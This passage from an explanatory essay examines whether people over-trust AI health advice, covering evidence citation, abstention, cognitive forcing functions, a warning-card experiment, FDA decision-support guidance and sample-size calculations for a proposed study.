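In real conversations, chatbots have often mentioned evidence without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed chats that ran until October 2025. Among exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim, 31.9% of the chatbot's answers used phrases that invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Current assistants may do better. In health advice, "your records show" would be a similar phrase, and the user has nothing to inspect unless the assistant also shows the entry.

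### Declining when data are missing

If the record contains no mammogram, the assistant's safest reply is that it can't find one. Training can make models better at abstaining, but abstention won't catch a result that is in the record but wrong, and it can withhold correct answers. If a model would answer 6 of 100 questions wrongly and it declines 10, including 4 of those 6, it prevents 4 errors and withholds 6 correct answers.

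A refusal can also provoke an argument. Biswas and Lin found that when people were seeking information, refusals were associated more with challenging the chatbot than with asking it for evidence or confirmation. Some of those challenges may have been justified. The researchers could see only what users typed next, not whether anyone looked up the answer or called a doctor.

A more useful reply would distinguish "you haven't had this test" from "I can't find this test", and ask for what is missing. OpenAI says it is improving its models' ability to ask for missing context. Asking Ruth whether she still takes apixaban would catch the error. But the assistant would have to ask even though the record appears complete, which is harder than noticing a gap.

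### Deciding before seeing the advice

When the assistant tells Ruth to avoid ibuprofen, it has already framed the problem for her. Before advising Ruth, an app could ask her to list the drugs she takes and say what she would do. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion.

*AI Watchdog* summarises research in which these steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong also significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

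Such steps don't reliably help. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing functions can even worsen automation bias.

The steps that reduced over-reliance most in the earlier experiment were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome. Users might soon tire of writing down their own answer before every reply, so an assistant could ask for one only when the decision concerns drugs or whether to seek care.

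Deciding first protects people mainly when they know something relevant. Ruth's own list would contradict the record, but she has no independent view of her kidney function to write down. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, confidence protected people only when they were right, so a prompt that strengthens a mistaken belief could lead someone to reject good advice.

### Warnings make people more doubtful

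Chatbots often display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better for health information. They preregistered the experiment, recruited 540 US adults and excluded 40 who failed an attention check.

The remaining 500 were in five groups. One group saw only the usual line. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad health answer. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

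| Outcome (1–5) | Usual line (116 people) | Risk cards (384 people) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | d = −0.45, p < 0.001 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use AI | 3.97 | 3.85 | p = 0.23 |

The cards reduced trust, and health cards reduced it more than general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect (p = 0.07). People's preference for AI over ordinary web search also weakened for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

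The experiment doesn't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. The conversations contained ordinary ChatGPT answers that the researchers had not edited or sorted into right and wrong, and participants did not have to accept or reject them. Measuring people's confidence in their own judgment is a poor substitute for testing it, because among participants who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models were the most confident.

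A trust questionnaire could show the same fall whether a warning makes people doubt all advice or makes them better at judging it. Measuring how often they follow right advice and wrong advice separately would distinguish the two effects. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice without a warning. If a warning reduces these figures to 70% and 40%, people have become more doubtful, but the gap is still 30 points. If it reduces only the second figure, to 40%, the gap widens to 40 points and people have become better judges.

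The written comments in the experiment suggest that participants gained more doubt than skill at checking answers. Many said they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. But some learned to see problems they had missed. One wrote that some responses had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them".

The fall in trust may also be temporary. Participants answered the questions soon after reading about failures, and the study did not follow them up. Even first-hand experience of errors doesn't always reduce trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe's *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people mainly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the respondents, 49% said that hallucinations (plausible but false answers) had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss.

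### What the FDA asks for

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and on low-risk wellness products. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), neither document specifically mentions AI.

Under a 2016 law, decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Another is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA also expects developers who want the exemption to provide clear documentation (Faegre Drinker, *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness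 and Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

The review criterion concerns professionals. The FDA's existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device, according to the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't regulate low-risk wellness products. Faegre Drinker advises wearable makers to limit their claims to general wellness and avoid claims about specific diseases.

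The review criterion has the same weakness as source links. A professional who can inspect the basis for a recommendation might not do so, and the basis might contain the error.

### An experiment that would answer the main question

To find out whether personal data makes people trust advice more than they should, researchers would have to vary the personal data and the correctness of the advice separately. They could recruit adults willing to share their records and wearable data, and randomly assign each to one of three forms of advice, all with the same recommendation.

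The table gives invented examples of wrong advice. In the first, the participant asks about an HbA1c result of 6.2%. This test reflects average blood sugar, and 6.2% is in the prediabetes range. In the second, the participant asks how to get fitter and knows that a knee injury rules out running, but the injury isn't in the record.

| Form of advice | Error that is hard to check | Checkable error |
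|---|---|---|
| Generic | A result of 6.2% is normal, so no follow-up is necessary. | Jogging three times a week is the best way to get fitter. |
| Personal in appearance only | Considering your profile, 6.2% is normal for you, so no follow-up is necessary. | For someone like you, jogging three times a week is the best way to get fitter. |
| Based on real data | You had 6.1% last year and 6.2% in March, which is steady and normal, so no follow-up is necessary. | Your watch puts your cardio fitness at 34, so jogging three times a week is the best way to get fitter. |

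Other participants would receive correct advice on the same subjects in the same three forms. The researchers would write all the answers in advance and match them for length and tone. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in the model's instructions could be mistaken for an effect of personal data, as may have happened in the DeepMind trial.

The second form is included because an answer can feel personal without using any data. If the second and third forms made people equally more likely to follow wrong advice, the appearance of personalisation would be enough to explain the effect. If only the third form did, the real details would be responsible. The checkable errors would test whether people use what they know about their knee to reject a mistake, or follow it because the advice also includes a correct fact about their fitness.

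After reading each answer, participants would choose what to do from a short list. The main results would be the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that they followed, with separate figures for the two kinds of error. A trust questionnaire afterwards could show whether trust predicts either share.

Some people would choose the wrong option even without advice, so another group should answer the questions without it to provide a baseline. Asking everyone to answer before seeing the advice would also provide a baseline, but that is one of the safeguards being tested.

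Participants must not leave believing the wrong advice. The researchers would have to choose decisions that can safely wait an hour, correct every error before the session ends, and offer a clinician's help to anyone with a worrying result. They could not test advice to ignore chest pain, so the results might not apply to emergencies.

The experiment would measure how often people follow wrong advice. The number of harmful acceptances also depends on how often assistants give wrong advice, so clinicians would still have to count how often real assistants make each kind of error, with and without the user's data.

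### How many people it would take

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose people follow 40% of wrong generic advice and 50% of wrong advice based on their own data. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding one that exists. With one answer from each person, the standard approximation is:

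people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Comparing two forms of advice therefore takes 770 people, and comparing all three takes 1,155. Correcting for three comparisons between the forms would raise this to about 513 per group, or roughly 1,540 in total.

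Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. At the same statistical power, a study would need about 1,700 people per group to detect the difference that Luettgau and colleagues found (73.6% against 77.7%).

These figures cover only wrong advice. To find out whether personal data raises the following of wrong advice *more* than that of right advice, researchers have to compare two differences, which statisticians call testing an interaction:

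interaction = (wrong personal − wrong generic) − (right personal − right generic)

A simple comparison splits N people into two groups of N/2. If individual answers have a variance of σ², each group's average has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 4σ²/N.

To estimate the interaction, researchers split the same N people into four groups of N/4. Each group's average has a variance of 4σ²/N, and the estimate combines four of these averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N. That is four times the variance of the simple comparison, so the researchers need four times as many people for the same precision. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 3,080 people, or 770 in each group.

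Interactions are often smaller than the effects they compare. If personal data made people 10 points more likely to follow wrong advice and 5 points more likely to follow right advice, the interaction would be only 5 points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample again, to about 12,300. The same arithmetic applies to comparing checkable errors with errors that are hard to check, and to testing whether a source link makes people less likely to follow wrong advice by a larger margin than right advice.

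Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose each participant receives four pieces of wrong advice, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2. The simple comparison would then need 385 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 4, or 154 people per group. But too many obvious mistakes could teach participants to distrust the adviser, so most of its answers should be right, as they would be in a good product. The researchers would also need a wide range of questions, or the result might apply only to particular topics, such as blood sugar or knees.

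Recruiting thousands of people is feasible, since Li and Aral had about 5,000 participants, as did Warren and colleagues. A university would find it harder to recruit that many people willing to share their medical records than would a company whose users have already connected theirs. But Li and Aral warn that search companies are unlikely to publish such experiments on their own products, and the same may be true of companies that sell health assistants.
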